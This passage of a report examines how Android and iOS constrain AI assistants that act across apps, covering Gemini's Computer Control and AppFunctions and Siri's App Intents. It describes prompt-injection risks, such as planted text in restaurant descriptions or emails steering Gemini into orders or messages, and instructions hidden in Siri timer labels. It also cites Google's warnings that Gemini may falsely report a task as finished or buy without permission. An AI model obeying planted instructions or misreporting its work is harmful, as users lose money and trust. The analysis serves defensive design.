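Critics can argue that the rule leaves work across apps to the platform's own assistant. Gemini reaches other apps through a privileged route that doesn't need the accessibility service. In March 2026, less than two months after the ban took effect, Google (2026) was promoting Android to developers as a system in which AI agents act across apps through Google's own framework. As of late November, Google's *Policy Deadlines* lists a coming rule against deceiving AI agents through that framework, but no change to the accessibility ban. The timing doesn't establish a motive, since a company might sensibly close a dangerous route while it builds a safer one. But independent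 developers lost the old route whether or not they could use the new one. The European Union has since ordered Google to open Android to rival assistants.

Review is also harder on small developers. In *Why I removed AccessibilityService from my Android app*, luis, a developer working alone, describes four rejections of his app for managing screen time. Google approved it two days after he deleted the service and 387 lines of working code. He had thought the feature essential, found that it wasn't, and called the policy "brutal but fair". The review led him to remove access that the app didn't need, but a large company could have dealt with four rejections much more easily.

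The exemption covers only the apps that Google recognises as accessibility tools, and disabled people rely on other apps too. Someone with a tremor may find a general assistant or an automation app more useful than any specialist product. Malwarebytes also points out that under Advanced Protection an app can be a password manager or an accessibility tool, but not both. A disabled journalist who has good reason to fear spyware may have to choose between Advanced Protection and the app that makes the phone usable. Specialist tools also serve a smaller market, so the best AI features may reach them late, even though their users would gain the most from an assistant that can press buttons for them.

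## Limits on what apps may do in the background

Android and iOS limit what most apps may run, record and display while off screen, although a trojan with accessibility access can work whether or not its victim is watching. The same limits apply to an assistant that is supposed to carry out a task while its user does something else.

### Why phones restrict hidden apps

Apple's developer talk *Finish tasks in the background* calls energy the most fundamental constraint on background work. An app in the background also competes with the app on the screen for memory and processor time.

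Hidden apps can also collect data without their users realising, as Wijesekera and colleagues found.

The third reason for limiting background apps is to prevent deception. Google describes background apps that showed ads over whatever the user was doing, or inserted a fake login screen among a real app's screens. Others put a transparent screen over an app to capture the user's taps.

### Android's rules

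Since Android 10, an app in the background generally can't open a screen. It has to post a notification, and the user decides whether to tap it. Android makes exceptions for the current keyboard, for apps with a visible window and for apps that the user has allowed to draw over other apps. Permission to draw over other apps is one of the two permissions that Fratantonio and colleagues exploited in Cloak and Dagger.

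Apps could also use another app's right to open screens through pending intents, the prepared requests that one app gives another. Apps built for Android 14 or later no longer grant this right automatically when they send a pending intent, and those built for Android 15 or later no longer grant it automatically when they create one. Google recommends that senders grant it only while they are visible.

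An app that needs to keep working can run a foreground service, which continues after the app leaves the screen and shows a notification while it runs. Apps built for Android 12 or later generally can't start one from the background. Since Android 14, developers have had to declare each service's type, such as location or camera, and request the matching permission. Google's *Foreground service timeouts* lists a limit of six hours in any 24 for data transfer and a separate six hours for media processing. The timer resets when the user brings the app back to the screen.

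Android is stricter about location, the camera and the microphone. A foreground service can normally use them only if it started while the app was visible or after the user took a deliberate action, such as tapping a notification. Google's *Background audio hardening* extends this "while-in-use" test to sound. An app built for Android 17 generally has to pass the test to play audio from the background. If it fails, Android mutes the playback without reporting an error.

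Android also displays an indicator when an app uses the camera, microphone or location. According to Google's *Privacy indicators*, users can tap it to see which apps have had access.

### The iPhone's rules

By default, iOS suspends an app soon after the user leaves it, and a suspended app gets no processor time. An app can ask for a little longer to finish something like saving a file. iOS also wakes apps for scheduled work, but doesn't guarantee when. For example, iOS may let a news app fetch articles shortly before the user normally opens it. Longer maintenance jobs run only when the phone is idle, and according to Apple's *BGProcessingTask* documentation, iOS can interrupt them.

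iOS 26 added a longer kind of task for work that the user has just requested, such as exporting a journal. The task must begin with an explicit action in the app, like pressing a button, and have a clear goal. iOS shows its progress in a Live Activity, a small display that updates as the work continues, and the user can cancel at any time. If progress is slow, iOS asks whether to go on, and it ends tasks that report no progress at all. Apple's *BGContinuedProcessingTask* adds that iOS may also stop a task abruptly when resources run short.

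Apple tells developers not to start these tasks automatically, even if the user once chose a setting that seems to allow it. People may not understand what an unexpected task is for and may cancel it.

iOS 27 takes a similar approach to App Intents, the actions that an app declares so that Siri and other parts of the system can run them. An App Intent normally has 30 seconds to finish. Apple's *Discover new capabilities in the App Intents framework* (2026) introduces a version that can run longer if it reports its progress, and iOS gives it a Live Activity with a stop button.

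### Finishing a task out of sight

An ordinary app can finish a long job by itself if the work stays inside the app. An assistant could summarise a long recording this way, using a foreground service on Android or a continued task on iOS 26.

An errand that spans several apps is much harder. Suppose an Android assistant starts arranging the airport trip and the user switches to a game. The assistant is then in the background, so Android won't normally let it open the ride app. Android doesn't send it a direct error message, so the assistant would have to check whether the ride app had appeared. If the user has let the assistant draw over other apps, it can open the ride app, but the ride app will cover the game.

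Developers of automation software noticed this problem when Android 10 came out. One developer had a remote-control app that opened screens only when its user told it to. The developer asked Google to let users allow this in the settings, or to exempt apps with a persistent notification. Google declined and pointed to the exceptions it had already made.

Android has a system permission that lets a privileged assistant open screens from the background despite the restriction. Gemini can also run a target app on a virtual display, so the task doesn't take over the user's screen. The European Union's order to open Android to rival assistants covers background execution, among other things.

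The last part of the errand, texting Ana when the user leaves, requires the assistant to wait. On Android, it could start a location service while it is on the screen and keep it running, since the six-hour limits don't cover location services. The continued task on iOS is a poor match because it requires progress reports, and an assistant has no progress to report while it waits for the user to leave.

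### Offering suggestions unasked

Any app with permission to send notifications can suggest something, such as leaving early because of traffic, but it normally can't open its own screen to do so. Google also restricts full-screen notifications. Since January 2025, among apps built for Android 14 or later, only calling and alarm apps can send them by default, and other apps must ask the user. Android 17 may also mute an assistant that tries to speak from the background.

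Knowing what to suggest is harder than displaying it, because the sandbox prevents an ordinary app from seeing, for example, that the user has just opened an airline's email. Android gives extra access to the assistant the user has selected. According to Google's *VoiceInteractionService*, that assistant can ask the system to show its window and to give it a screenshot and other information about the app on the screen.

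On the iPhone, a third-party app can supply suggestions without receiving information about when they are relevant. In Apple's example, a music app registers playlists for running, and iOS offers them when somebody sets up a run in the Fitness app. This is good for privacy because the music app doesn't have to monitor the Fitness app. But iOS controls whether the suggestion appears, and Siri can learn from actions that many apps report to the system, while an independent assistant has no such view across apps.

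These limits suit suggestions fairly well. A person who didn't ask for help loses little if it arrives as a notification, and an assistant that could open a window whenever it had a suggestion would soon be as annoying as the advertisements Google was trying to stop.

### Listening for a wake word

An assistant that responds to its spoken name has to process sound before the user asks for anything. An ordinary Android app could do this with a microphone service, but the user would have to open the app first, and probably again after every restart, and the microphone indicator would stay on all day. An iPhone app can continue a recording that the user started, but a suspended app can't listen for its name.

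Android treats the selected assistant differently from other apps, keeping its service running all the time so that it can listen for wake words. The system can also give it microphone access without a visible screen. The user chooses which assistant gets this treatment, and it doesn't have to be the device maker's own.

Android has also exempted this listening from the microphone indicator. OmniROM's *RESTRICT AUTOMERGE Disable the Trusted Hotword requirement*, a copy of a change to Android's code, removed the indicator for wake-word audio in any process. The engineers meant this to be temporary and planned to restore a rule that exempts an assistant only if it uses an isolated detector. Some exemption is reasonable, since an indicator that is always on would give the user no information. But the planned rule makes more sense than a blanket exemption, because leaving the indicator off is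 safe only if the detector can't pass ordinary conversation to the rest of the assistant.

### What being on the screen used to mean

A phone can't detect what its owner knows or wants, so both systems use an app's visibility as evidence. If an app is on the screen, somebody probably opened it and can see what it is doing. Google recommends that an app lend another app its right to open screens only while the lending app is visible, because this "more strongly ensures" that the launch results from the user's interaction.

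A user may want the assistant to order a car without looking at the ride app. The assistant can also open an app the user never meant to use. If it opens the ride app and Android counts the app as in use, Android may let the app read the phone's location. Android also treats a tap on a notification as a sign of the user's intent, so an assistant that can tap could produce that sign itself unless Android distinguishes simulated taps from real ones. The assistant might also renew another app's six-hour allowance by opening it.

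Signals such as indicators and notifications could restore some of the user's knowledge. Whether they do depends on people noticing them.

### Whether people notice the signals

In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Privacy Indicators*, Guerra, Scalabrino and colleagues (2023) asked 122 Android users to complete tasks in imitation versions of popular apps on their own phones. Two tasks, taking a photo in WhatsApp and making a call in Messenger, obviously used the camera or microphone. In the others, the imitation Twitter app used the camera while participants posted a tweet, and the imitation Spotify app used the microphone while they looked for a song. Each participant saw Android's coloured indicator dot in half of the tasks. After every task, the researchers asked whether the app had used the camera or microphone, and when.

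The dot made almost no difference. The researchers then designed a pop-up that named the app and what it was using, with red bands moving at the sides of the screen. They compared it with the dot in a second experiment with 38 people. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Use of camera or microphone | No indicator, first experiment | Dot, first experiment | Dot, second experiment | Pop-up, second experiment |
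|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 77.5% | 83.3% | 73.7% | 94.7% |
| Hidden | 0% | 5.0% | 10.5% | 71.1% |

Only six of 120 people noticed the hidden use when the dot was visible, even though the researchers had explained the dot and made everyone go through a demonstration beforehand. Lack of practice explains little of this, since only four of the 33 regular users of Android 12 or later noticed. Distraction also explains little, since only ten of the 114 people who had missed the hidden use corrected their answer after seeing screenshots, one of which showed the dot.

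Sound may not alert users much better. In *Aware* (2016), malware took a photo while participants were browsing the web, and the phone made its usual shutter noise. Only 18% noticed it, though 62% had said they were highly concerned about camera misuse. Most participants were students.

The pop-up's result is encouraging, but it comes from a small test in which people had just learned what the pop-up meant, and some had also taken part in the first experiment. The pop-up lasted five seconds, which is fine for an occasional photo. But Wijesekera and colleagues recorded about 213 sensitive accesses an hour. At that rate, pop-ups would be on the screen for nearly 18 minutes of every hour, and people would soon learn to ignore them.

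Android's indicators also cover only a small part of what an assistant does. On the airport trip, the location indicator might appear when the ride app finds the pickup point. No indicator would appear when the assistant read the user's email or copied a line from it into another app.

### Notifications, live views and stop buttons

A persistent notification could show that an assistant is working. Android already requires one for foreground services, though users have been able to dismiss it by default since Android 13. "Assistant is running" is too vague to be much use. A user would learn more from "Booking a car to Terminal 2", updated when the assistant moves to another app.

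A live view, such as the one Gemini offers of its virtual display, gives the most detail. It should help a user who is suspicious or wants to know why an errand is taking so long. Most of the time nobody will watch it, because users delegate errands so they can do something else.

Apple's continued tasks are a better model in some ways, because they tie the work to a specific request and give the user an easy way to end it. But progress reports don't show whether the assistant is doing the right thing. It could report steady progress until it has paid for a car to the wrong airport. Apple advises developers not to use background time for work that needs consent or input, and assistants should follow the same rule within an errand. The assistant could search for cars in the background, then stop and bring the user back with a prominent alert before accepting the fare.

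A stop button also has to make clear what it will do. *I'm trying not to get hacked* (Johnson, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) studied how seven adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities responded to security and privacy notifications. When participants were unsure what would happen next, some hesitated, avoided the choice or looked for help. The researchers recommend showing how an action leads to its outcome, which would help other users too. Once an assistant has booked the car, "Stop" could mean cancelling the ride or only not sending the text to Ana.

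## Gemini on Android: AppFunctions and Computer Control

Gemini can carry out tasks without the background limits that apply to ordinary Android apps. Android gives it two routes into other apps: AppFunctions, which are structured actions, and Computer Control, which automates the screen on a virtual display. Google tells developers that they are "fully in control" with AppFunctions (Android Developers, *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system*), but says that the preloaded assistant is in control with Computer Control.

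### Functions that an app offers

A developer marks parts of an app's code as AppFunctions, such as "create note" or "send message", and describes what each one does and what inputs it needs. Google's software library writes these descriptions into a file that ships with the app, and Android indexes them. An assistant can then search the index, pick a function that suits the user's request, fill in the inputs and ask Android to run it. Android Developers' *Overview of AppFunctions* compares AppFunctions to the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI systems to tools, but AppFunctions run on the phone instead of a company's server.

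In one of Google's examples, a user asks the assistant to add the ingredients of a noodle recipe in Lisa's email to a shopping list. The assistant calls the mail app's search function, picks out the ingredients from the matching emails, and passes them to a shopping app function that accepts a list of items. The shopping app gets no access to the mail, and the assistant receives only the emails that match the search. But the search may return several emails, and Android doesn't control which parts of them the assistant copies into the list.

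An assistant needs the EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS permission to call an app's functions, but AOSP Books' *AI, AppFunctions, and Computer Control*, a guide to Android's source code, describes two further checks. The assistant must be on an approved list, which Google can update remotely, and it must have access to the target app. Android stores that access separately for each pair of assistant and app. The user can grant or refuse it, but a phone can also come with some grants already in place, so an assistant may be able to call an app's functions before the user has made a choice.

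Android then checks that the function is switched on, since developers can turn off their own functions at any time. If every check passes, Android sends the request to the target app along with the assistant's name and signing certificate. The app can then identify its caller, which it often can't do in ordinary calls between apps. A ride company could accept bookings from Gemini and refuse them from an assistant it doesn't recognize.

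Android also keeps a history of which assistant called which app, when, and for how long. According to utzcoz, who analysed Android's source code in March 2026, the history goes back seven days. The record of a purchase may therefore be gone by the time the user sees the charge on a monthly bill. Each entry can also record whether the call came from a user's request or a scheduled task, although the assistant supplies that detail.

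Some access also outlasts the task. If a function returns a photo or another file, Android can give the assistant permission to open it. This permission typically lasts until the phone restarts, according to AOSP Books, and many people go weeks without restarting.

AppFunctions require Android 16 or later. When Google last described their status, in May 2026, their connection to Gemini was in private preview for trusted testers, with a limited number of apps and assistants taking part. Developers could write and test the functions, but Gemini wouldn't necessarily call them.

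### Operating an app through its screens

Computer Control doesn't need the target app's developer to do anything. Android Developers' *Android Computer Control* describes a process with four steps.

The assistant requests a session from Android and names up to six apps, which it will use one after another. Android allows only one active session at a time. It then shows the user a dialog asking whether the assistant may automate those apps. If the user agrees, Android runs the apps on a virtual display, much as a phone casts an app to a television. The assistant takes a screenshot, chooses an action, sends a tap, swipe or text, and takes another screenshot. It can hand the app over to the user, for example to confirm a payment, and the user can also take over unprompted.

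An assistant needs the ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL permission to request a Computer Control session. Android Authority's *Android’s new Computer Control feature shows the Rabbit R1 was ahead* (2025) explains that only apps signed with a certificate on a list inside Android can hold it. Gemini is therefore a privileged assistant on phones where it has the permission, and users can't grant the same permission to another company's assistant in the settings.

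Computer Control gives an assistant much narrower access than the accessibility switch does. A session covers a few named apps on a separate display and closes when the work is done or the assistant crashes. AOSP Books describes code that also lets the assistant read the tree of items on that display, which is the same kind of information an accessibility service gets for the whole phone.

A setting in Android's code determines how strictly a session is limited to its named apps. Ramin's *Implement ComputerControl Activity policy* describes three versions. Under the strict policy, only the named apps can open. The relaxed policy also allows apps that have no icon on the home screen. With neither policy in force, any app can open except the permission controller, the part of Android that shows runtime prompts. In every version, the assistant gets an error if it tries to launch an app it didn't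 name, but without the strict policy a named app might open another one, such as when a ride app sends the user to a web page. The code alone doesn't show which version Google turned on for Gemini. 9to5Google's *Gemini automation on Pixel 10, S26 can book rides and place orders* reported at launch that Gemini can't access the "rest of your device".

All three versions keep the permission controller off the virtual display, so an assistant in a session can't tap "Allow" when the ride app asks for the user's contacts. Agents often did so in the experiment with imitation permission dialogs. Here a person has to grant any new permission, which protects the user even when the model misjudges the request.

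The virtual display is on the phone, but 9to5Google reported that Google processes what appears on it in the cloud. Anything a target app shows during a session may therefore leave the phone, including information unrelated to the task, such as the home address saved in a ride app. The sandbox doesn't prevent this, because it protects the app's files but not pictures of its screens.

### From six apps to 114

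Google spent months tuning Gemini's screen automation on food and ride apps, according to Google's *A smarter, more proactive Android with Gemini Intelligence*. The feature reached users in March 2026 with six apps: Uber, Uber Eats, Lyft, DoorDash, Grubhub and Starbucks. It came first to Samsung's Galaxy S26 phones, then to Google's Pixel 10 phones. In July, Google said it was expanding support to more than 40 apps but did not publish a full list.

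*Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes a list of supported apps that Siddiqui found in November. Google sends the list from its servers to phones with Android 17. On 12 November, it had 114 apps on the regular version of Android, eight more than two days earlier, and 134 on an early test version. Most of the eight new apps were Australian and Canadian, although Google hadn't announced the feature in either country.

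Each entry on the list pairs the app's name with its signing certificate, so an impostor app named Uber doesn't qualify. The list also hampers malicious apps like those Wu and colleagues tested, because their developers would first have to get them listed. But a listed app can still show text written by strangers, including restaurant descriptions, customer reviews and messages from drivers, which the certificate doesn't authenticate.

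Being on the list doesn't guarantee that Gemini can automate an app. Siddiqui found Microsoft Word and Outlook there, but Gemini couldn't yet operate either directly. Gemini also seems unable to automate apps that aren't listed. In India, it could order from Zomato and Blinkit but not from their unlisted rivals Swiggy and Zepto.

In June, Google's help page limited screen automation to adults in the United States and South Korea. On 10 November, Google added Britain, India and Japan, where it works on the Pixel 10, Pixel 11 and Galaxy S26 (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps*). Google's announcement also brought the wider set of Gemini features to a Motorola phone (Thirumalai, 2026, *Gemini Intelligence*). Gemini allows about five screen automation requests a day for free users and up to 120 for those on the most expensive subscription, according to Android Central's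 *Gemini on the Pixel 10 can now handle tasks*.

### Asking the user

Google's help page *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* describes a permission that lets Gemini read and interact with other apps' screens. Users can set it to "Always allow", "Ask every time" or "Do not allow", and change it at any time.

The setting may be harder to find in practice. *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10* (Singh, 2026) reports no such switch on the test phone. Instead, Singh had to give permission for each new app in a small pop-up that appeared after a command involving it. This fits Google's developer guide, in which Android shows its dialog when an assistant first tries to use a target app. Google's gradual release of the feature may explain the missing switch, but a person who regrets tapping "Always allow" needs to be able to find it.

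"Ask every time" works better here than for most permissions because one session can cover a whole errand. If each request needed one session, a free user would see only about five prompts a day. "Always allow" is the familiar standing grant, though it doesn't let an assistant open every app on the phone. In addition, utzcoz found that Android ignores taps on the dialog while another window covers it, which should stop a trojan from hiding the question under a fake loading screen.

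During a task, Gemini may pause and ask the user to take control to enter a password or payment details, sign in, create an account or complete a purchase. For some smaller steps, it is meant to ask for confirmation and then perform the action itself. Google's examples are sending a message to a driver and changing a delivery address. The user can watch the virtual display, take control or stop the task at any point.

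When two journalists tested Gemini, it left the final payment to them. Siddiqui asked it to order food on Zomato, and it found the dish, chose the right portion and added a free dessert. Singh asked it to compare prices for an Uber to the airport, buy groceries and repeat an old coffee order, which it managed with some back and forth. Singh concluded that people needn't worry "just yet" about the AI emptying their accounts.

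Google warns on its help page that Gemini might tap the wrong button, order the wrong quantity, report that it has finished when it hasn't, or complete a purchase without the user's permission. A few successful orders can't rule out a mistake that happens once in a thousand. Google also warns that hidden instructions in an app, email or website might trick Gemini into placing an order, changing an address or sending messages. It advises people not to use the feature in emergencies or for tasks involving sensitive information, and tells them they are responsible for what Gemini does, including unexpected purchases.

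The help page calls monitoring the most important protection. Singh watched out of fascination with a new feature, but people will probably watch less after they have ordered coffee this way many times.

### Fixed rules and good intentions

Google's safeguards include rules that Android applies to any assistant and behaviour that Google has tried to build into Gemini. Google's wording usually distinguishes the two. An assistant "must have" the permission to start a session, but Gemini "may pause" before a payment, "aims to ask" before it sends a message, and "is designed to" stick to the relevant apps and actions.

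| Matter | What Android enforces | What depends on Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Who can operate apps | Only preloaded assistants with an approved certificate | Nothing |
| The user's agreement | A system dialog, unless the user has already chosen "always" | Showing the user a plan of the task when one is needed |
| Which apps it uses | At most six per session; under the strict policy, no others can open | Naming only the apps that the task needs |
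| Runtime prompts | The assistant can't reach them | Nothing |
| Payments | No check in Google's guide | Stopping so that the user can complete the order |
| Messages and changes of address | No check in Google's guide | Asking the user first |
| Instructions planted by strangers | No check in Google's guide | Recognising and ignoring them |
| Data moving between the named apps | No check in Google's guide | Copying only what the task needs |

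People are most likely to misunderstand the row on payments. Android apparently doesn't block an assistant from pressing the final "Order" button, since Google warns that Gemini might buy something without permission. Android probably couldn't enforce such a block in every app, because it has no general way to tell which button spends money. The ride app can add its own check, such as a fingerprint.

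Fixed software, rather than the model's judgment, may enforce some of the protections that depend on Gemini, such as the confirmation rules that Google extended after the calendar-invitation attacks. But the software has to recognise when a tap on an unfamiliar screen is a purchase, and it could fail to apply the rule if the model misreads the screen.

The fixed rules in Android's half of the table limit how much damage a misled assistant can do. A hidden instruction in a restaurant's description might make Gemini order ten pizzas, but under the strict policy it couldn't make Gemini open a bank app that the session doesn't include. These rules work best between apps, and protection within an app that the user has approved depends almost entirely on Gemini.

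### When the phone is locked

In July, Vargas (2026) reported in *Android's most powerful app permission* that Android 17 may let trusted apps control screen content while the phone is locked, and that Google was preparing a clearer warning for users. Vargas called the permission system unfinished.

Android's code supports part of this. In October 2025, Android Authority found that an assistant requesting a session must specify whether the virtual display should stay unlocked and usable after the phone locks. The phone must be unlocked when the session starts. Both utzcoz and AOSP Books found the same option in later code, along with an error returned when an assistant requests a session on a locked phone. So Android has a way to continue a task while the phone is locked, but neither Google's guide to Computer Control nor its help page for Gemini mentions it. They also don't confirm that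 Android 17 offers the permission to users or that Gemini uses it.

The feature would be useful, since people tend to put their phones away after asking for something. It would also change what locking a phone does. A thief couldn't start a session, but the owner's mail app might stay open on the virtual display, and the owner would have no chance to notice a mistake. A separate permission with a blunt warning makes sense, because someone who lets Gemini book a car hasn't necessarily agreed to let it keep working after they lock the phone.

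### Phones that employers manage

Employers get firmer controls than anyone else. Android Developers' *What's new for enterprise in Android 17* explains that assistants can't automate apps inside a work profile, the separate area for an employee's work apps. An administrator can turn off automation on phones that the employer fully manages and on the personal side of phones that it owns. A second policy turns off AppFunctions. Google added the control over automation quickly. In March, utzcoz had found no employer policy for Computer Control in the code.

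The defaults vary with the type of phone. According to Bayton's *New in Android 17 for enterprise*, Android allows automation on fully managed phones unless the administrator blocks it, so Computer Control is allowed even at companies that don't know about it. The blocking policy is easy to miss because Google reused an old one for streaming apps to nearby devices. As of June 2026, Google's standard management service had no setting for either AppFunctions or Computer Control, so administrators needed management software that could set Android's policies directly.

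Google doesn't offer Gemini's screen automation to people who sign in with a work or school account, though that wouldn't stop an employee from using a personal account on a company phone.

### The airport trip by both routes

The table shows how the errand would proceed by each route, assuming the mail, ride and messaging apps all offer suitable AppFunctions and are all on Google's list for Computer Control.

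| Step | AppFunctions | Computer Control |
|---|---|---|
| Getting permission | Android checks Gemini's access to each app separately | Android asks about the apps that Gemini names for the session |
| Finding the flight | The mail app returns the emails that match a search | Gemini opens the mail app and sees whatever is on the screen |
| Booking the car | Gemini sends a pickup point, a destination and a time | Gemini types these into the ride app and taps through the options |
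| Paying | The ride company decides whether its function can complete a booking | Gemini should stop and hand the app to the user |
| Texting Ana | Gemini calls a function with Ana's number and a message | Gemini opens the messaging app, types the text and should ask before sending |
| Checking afterwards | Android's history shows three apps and the time of each call | Android keeps track of which apps are under automation at the moment |

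AppFunctions expose less data than computer control does. The mail app doesn't show Gemini the doctor's message next to the airline's unless that message also matches the search. The ride company receives three inputs in a format it chose. The text of the airline's email can still carry a prompt injection. A function with a "destination" input gives an attacker fewer options than a full screen does, but a "message to Ana" input can hold any text.

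Screen automation is easier for the user to follow than AppFunctions, which run out of sight. A user who opens the live view can see if Gemini chooses the wrong terminal for a ride, and can then take over. Google's overview doesn't describe a confirmation before an AppFunction runs, so the assistant or the target app would have to add one. A ride company, for example, could write a function that prepares a booking but leaves the customer to confirm it.

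Neither route handles the condition "when I leave" well. An AppFunction can send the text, but something else has to detect that the user has left. With Computer Control, Gemini could keep a session open for hours, but it couldn't start another during that time. If it closed the session and requested a new one when the user left, the phone would have to be unlocked. A user who chose "Ask every time" would also get a dialog on the way out.

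On a phone today, the errand would probably use two systems. Gemini reaches Gmail through Connected Apps, which links a user's accounts to Gemini without using the apps' screens. According to Google's help page, Gemini uses a connection where one exists, and screen automation doesn't work on apps available that way. So Gemini could find the flight through the Gmail connection and book the car through Computer Control. Connected Apps has its own settings, and turning off screen automation doesn't turn it off. No single prompt covers passing flight details from Connected Apps to Computer Control.

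### One answer, thirty flows

In the consent dialog for Computer Control, users choose which apps Gemini may operate, but not what information it may carry between them. Once Gemini has read one app's screen, it can type what it read into any other app in the session.

Count each direction separately, because sending a flight time from the mail app to the ride app is different from sending a ride history to the mail app. In a session with n apps, information can leave any of the n and arrive in any of the other n − 1, so the number of directed flows is

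n × (n − 1)

For the largest session that Android allows, that comes to 6 × 5 = 30. One tap on "Allow" permits all of them.

Using the apps one after another doesn't reduce the number much. If Gemini visited each app exactly once, information could move only from earlier apps to later ones, which would give 15 flows. But Google's guide doesn't forbid an assistant from going back to an app, and real errands often require it, for example to check a booking reference. Separate pop-ups for each app, like those Singh saw, wouldn't change the total either, because the user's answers would cover only the six apps, not the flows between them.

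The airport trip uses three apps, so there are 3 × 2 = 6 possible flows between them. The trip needs one, to send the departure time and terminal from the mail app to the ride app, and might need a second if the user wants Ana to know when the car will arrive. The user would probably refuse some other transfers, such as old emails going to the ride company or Ana's messages going anywhere.

These numbers don't include data that passes through Gemini itself. According to the help page, Gemini can share information from a chat with Connected Apps, so anything it reads on the virtual display and repeats in the chat could reach apps beyond the six in the session.

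Users would not answer 30 questions before ordering a taxi, but the current dialog could be more informative without getting longer. For example, it could read, "Use your flight time from Mail to book a car in Uber?" The user would then know about the one data flow that matters, and the system could compare that flow with what Gemini later types. This would be harder than checking an app's name, because Android would have to recognise a flight time in a screenshot and again in a text field.

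### Whether an app can refuse

A company can keep Gemini from using AppFunctions in its app by not writing any, switching them off or rejecting a particular caller. Neither Google's guide nor its help page describes a similar way for developers to opt out of Computer Control. According to the guide, Computer Control can target apps without any changes by their developers, though an assistant may limit which apps it automates.

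An existing Android setting could conceivably let developers keep their apps out of Computer Control sessions. *Add manifest attribute for display across devices* (Chilun, 2021) introduced the setting so that developers could stop a screen of their app from streaming to a remote device, and Computer Control builds on the same system that streams phone apps to Chromebooks. A later change, in e Foundation's copy of the code, makes Android ignore the setting on virtual displays that it marks as secure. Ramin's code marks the Computer Control display as "trusted", a different property, and Google doesn't say in its guide whether the display is also secure. A developer could test the setting on a current phone, but without a promise from Google, the result might change with the next update.

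A company could also try to make automation impractical through measures such as hiding its screens from capture or asking for a fingerprint at every step. The guide doesn't explain how hidden screens behave in a session, and constant fingerprint checks would annoy customers using the app themselves. The company would also struggle to count the bookings that come from Gemini, because Google describes no signal that a target app could use to detect that an assistant is operating it.

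The developer, one of the three parties in Android's multi-party consent, therefore has no documented way to keep Gemini out of its app. Uber, for example, has no switch to block Gemini from the Uber app, even though an employer can block it from every app on a company phone.

Companies that would welcome Gemini also depend on Google. Zepto may be glad to take grocery orders from an assistant, and it can prepare AppFunctions for when Google opens them to everyone. Until then, its customers can't order through Gemini's screen automation unless Google adds Zepto to the list.

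## Siri on iOS 27: actions that apps declare

On the iPhone, Siri can act in another developer's app only through actions that the developer has declared, which Apple calls App Intents. Android has no documented way for a company to keep Gemini out of its app. App Intents are unrelated to Android's intents, and their nearest Android counterpart is AppFunctions.

iOS 27 introduced Siri AI, a version of Siri built around a large language model. It is a privileged assistant, and Apple keeps the work of combining apps for it. In a question-and-answer session at WWDC, its developer conference, Apple (2026) took a question from a developer who wanted an app to run other apps' actions itself. The engineers replied that the system does the combining, and cited privacy and safety.

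### What a developer declares

A developer describes an app's content as entities and its functions as actions. Apple's *Build intelligent Siri experiences with App Schemas* (2026) uses a sample messaging app, UnicornChat, whose entities are contacts, conversations and messages. Each entity has an identifier and properties, such as a message's text and author. Each action lists the inputs it needs. Apple says declared actions can also appear outside Siri, in the Shortcuts app or on the iPhone's Action button.

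When iOS 27 came out, Siri AI also required a schema, a standard form that Apple has written for a common action or kind of content. The schema for sending a message, for example, has fields for a recipient and text. Apple trains Siri's model to recognise the many ways people ask for each action, so developers don't have to supply phrases, but they do have to fit their apps to Apple's form. Some schemas come in pairs. An app that lets Siri send messages won't build unless it also lets Siri draft them, which Siri needs to do when it asks the user to confirm.

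### How Siri finds the right email

A developer can add entities to the phone's semantic index, which lets Siri search them by meaning. If a user asks for messages about movies, Siri can find one that mentions only a film's title. Apple's engineers said that only the system and the app that supplied the content can search it, which excludes even other apps from the same developer.

When content is too large or changes too fast to index, Siri passes each search to the app as it happens. The app can return whatever the developer chooses, which gives the developer more control than indexing does.

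Siri can also use what is on the screen. Developers can label parts of a screen with entities, so that "this message" refers to a particular message. Apple (2026) explains in a session on advanced features that without labels, Siri can still read the visible text when the user makes a request, but can't act on the items shown. So if a banking app declares nothing, Siri can't make payments through it, but can still read a balance that is on the screen when the user makes a request. The session doesn't describe a way for developers to hide that text.

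### Who decides that an action runs

People using an app by hand choose each action by pressing its button, but when they tell Siri what they want, the language model chooses the action and fills in its inputs. Apple's *Secure your app* (2026), a WWDC session on the risks of AI agents, states that "it is the model which decides which intent to call".

iOS then rates the risk before the action runs. Part of the rating comes from the schema. Deleting things counts as risky, and so does sending data out or changing something that other people share. The rest comes from the state of the system at that moment. If the total is high, iOS asks the user to confirm, and if the user declines, the action never reaches the app.

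Apple's example shows how even setting a timer can be risky. A timer can have a label, which the model writes. Text planted by a stranger could make the model store an instruction in the label, and Siri would read it again the next time the user asked about timers. Asking for confirmation before setting every timer would annoy users, so iOS asks only in some circumstances. Apple doesn't list them, but the example suggests that it matters whether the model has just read something untrusted.

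This improves on the ordinary phone permission, which applies regardless of the circumstances. It should also keep the questions few enough for people to read them. But nobody outside Apple can predict when a question will appear, since Apple's engineers nearly always write that Siri "may" confirm.

Whether Siri asks for confirmation also depends on what developers report. By default, Siri treats an app's content as private to the user and may skip confirmation for it. For example, it may move a personal appointment without asking but ask before moving a lunch with guests. It can distinguish the two only if the calendar's developer has adopted a new interface that marks shared content. If the developer forgets, Siri will ask too rarely, and users are unlikely to notice until it has moved a shared appointment without asking.

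An app can add its own prompt asking the user to confirm or cancel an action. Apple tells developers to show one, by calling *requestConfirmation()*, before any work that might be destructive or unsafe. According to Apple's *App Intents updates*, developers can also limit the prompt to certain situations and, since June 2026, make an action reversible. For some tasks an undo button is more useful than a prompt, but undoing a sent text doesn't help if the recipient has already read it.

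### Siri on a locked phone

People can use Siri without unlocking their phone, so a thief can too. Apple therefore lets each action require the phone to be unlocked first. Every schema has a default that developers can make stricter but not weaker. If they try to weaken it, the app won't build, and the error message gives the minimum Apple allows. According to a reply in *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, the risk rating can trigger this check as well as confirmation.

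Like the best parts of the older permission model, the rule lets Apple set a minimum level of protection that no developer or language model can lower. But unlocking the phone shows only that the owner is probably holding it. It doesn't help if the owner asks an innocent question and Siri then reads a malicious email.

### From fixed schemas to any action

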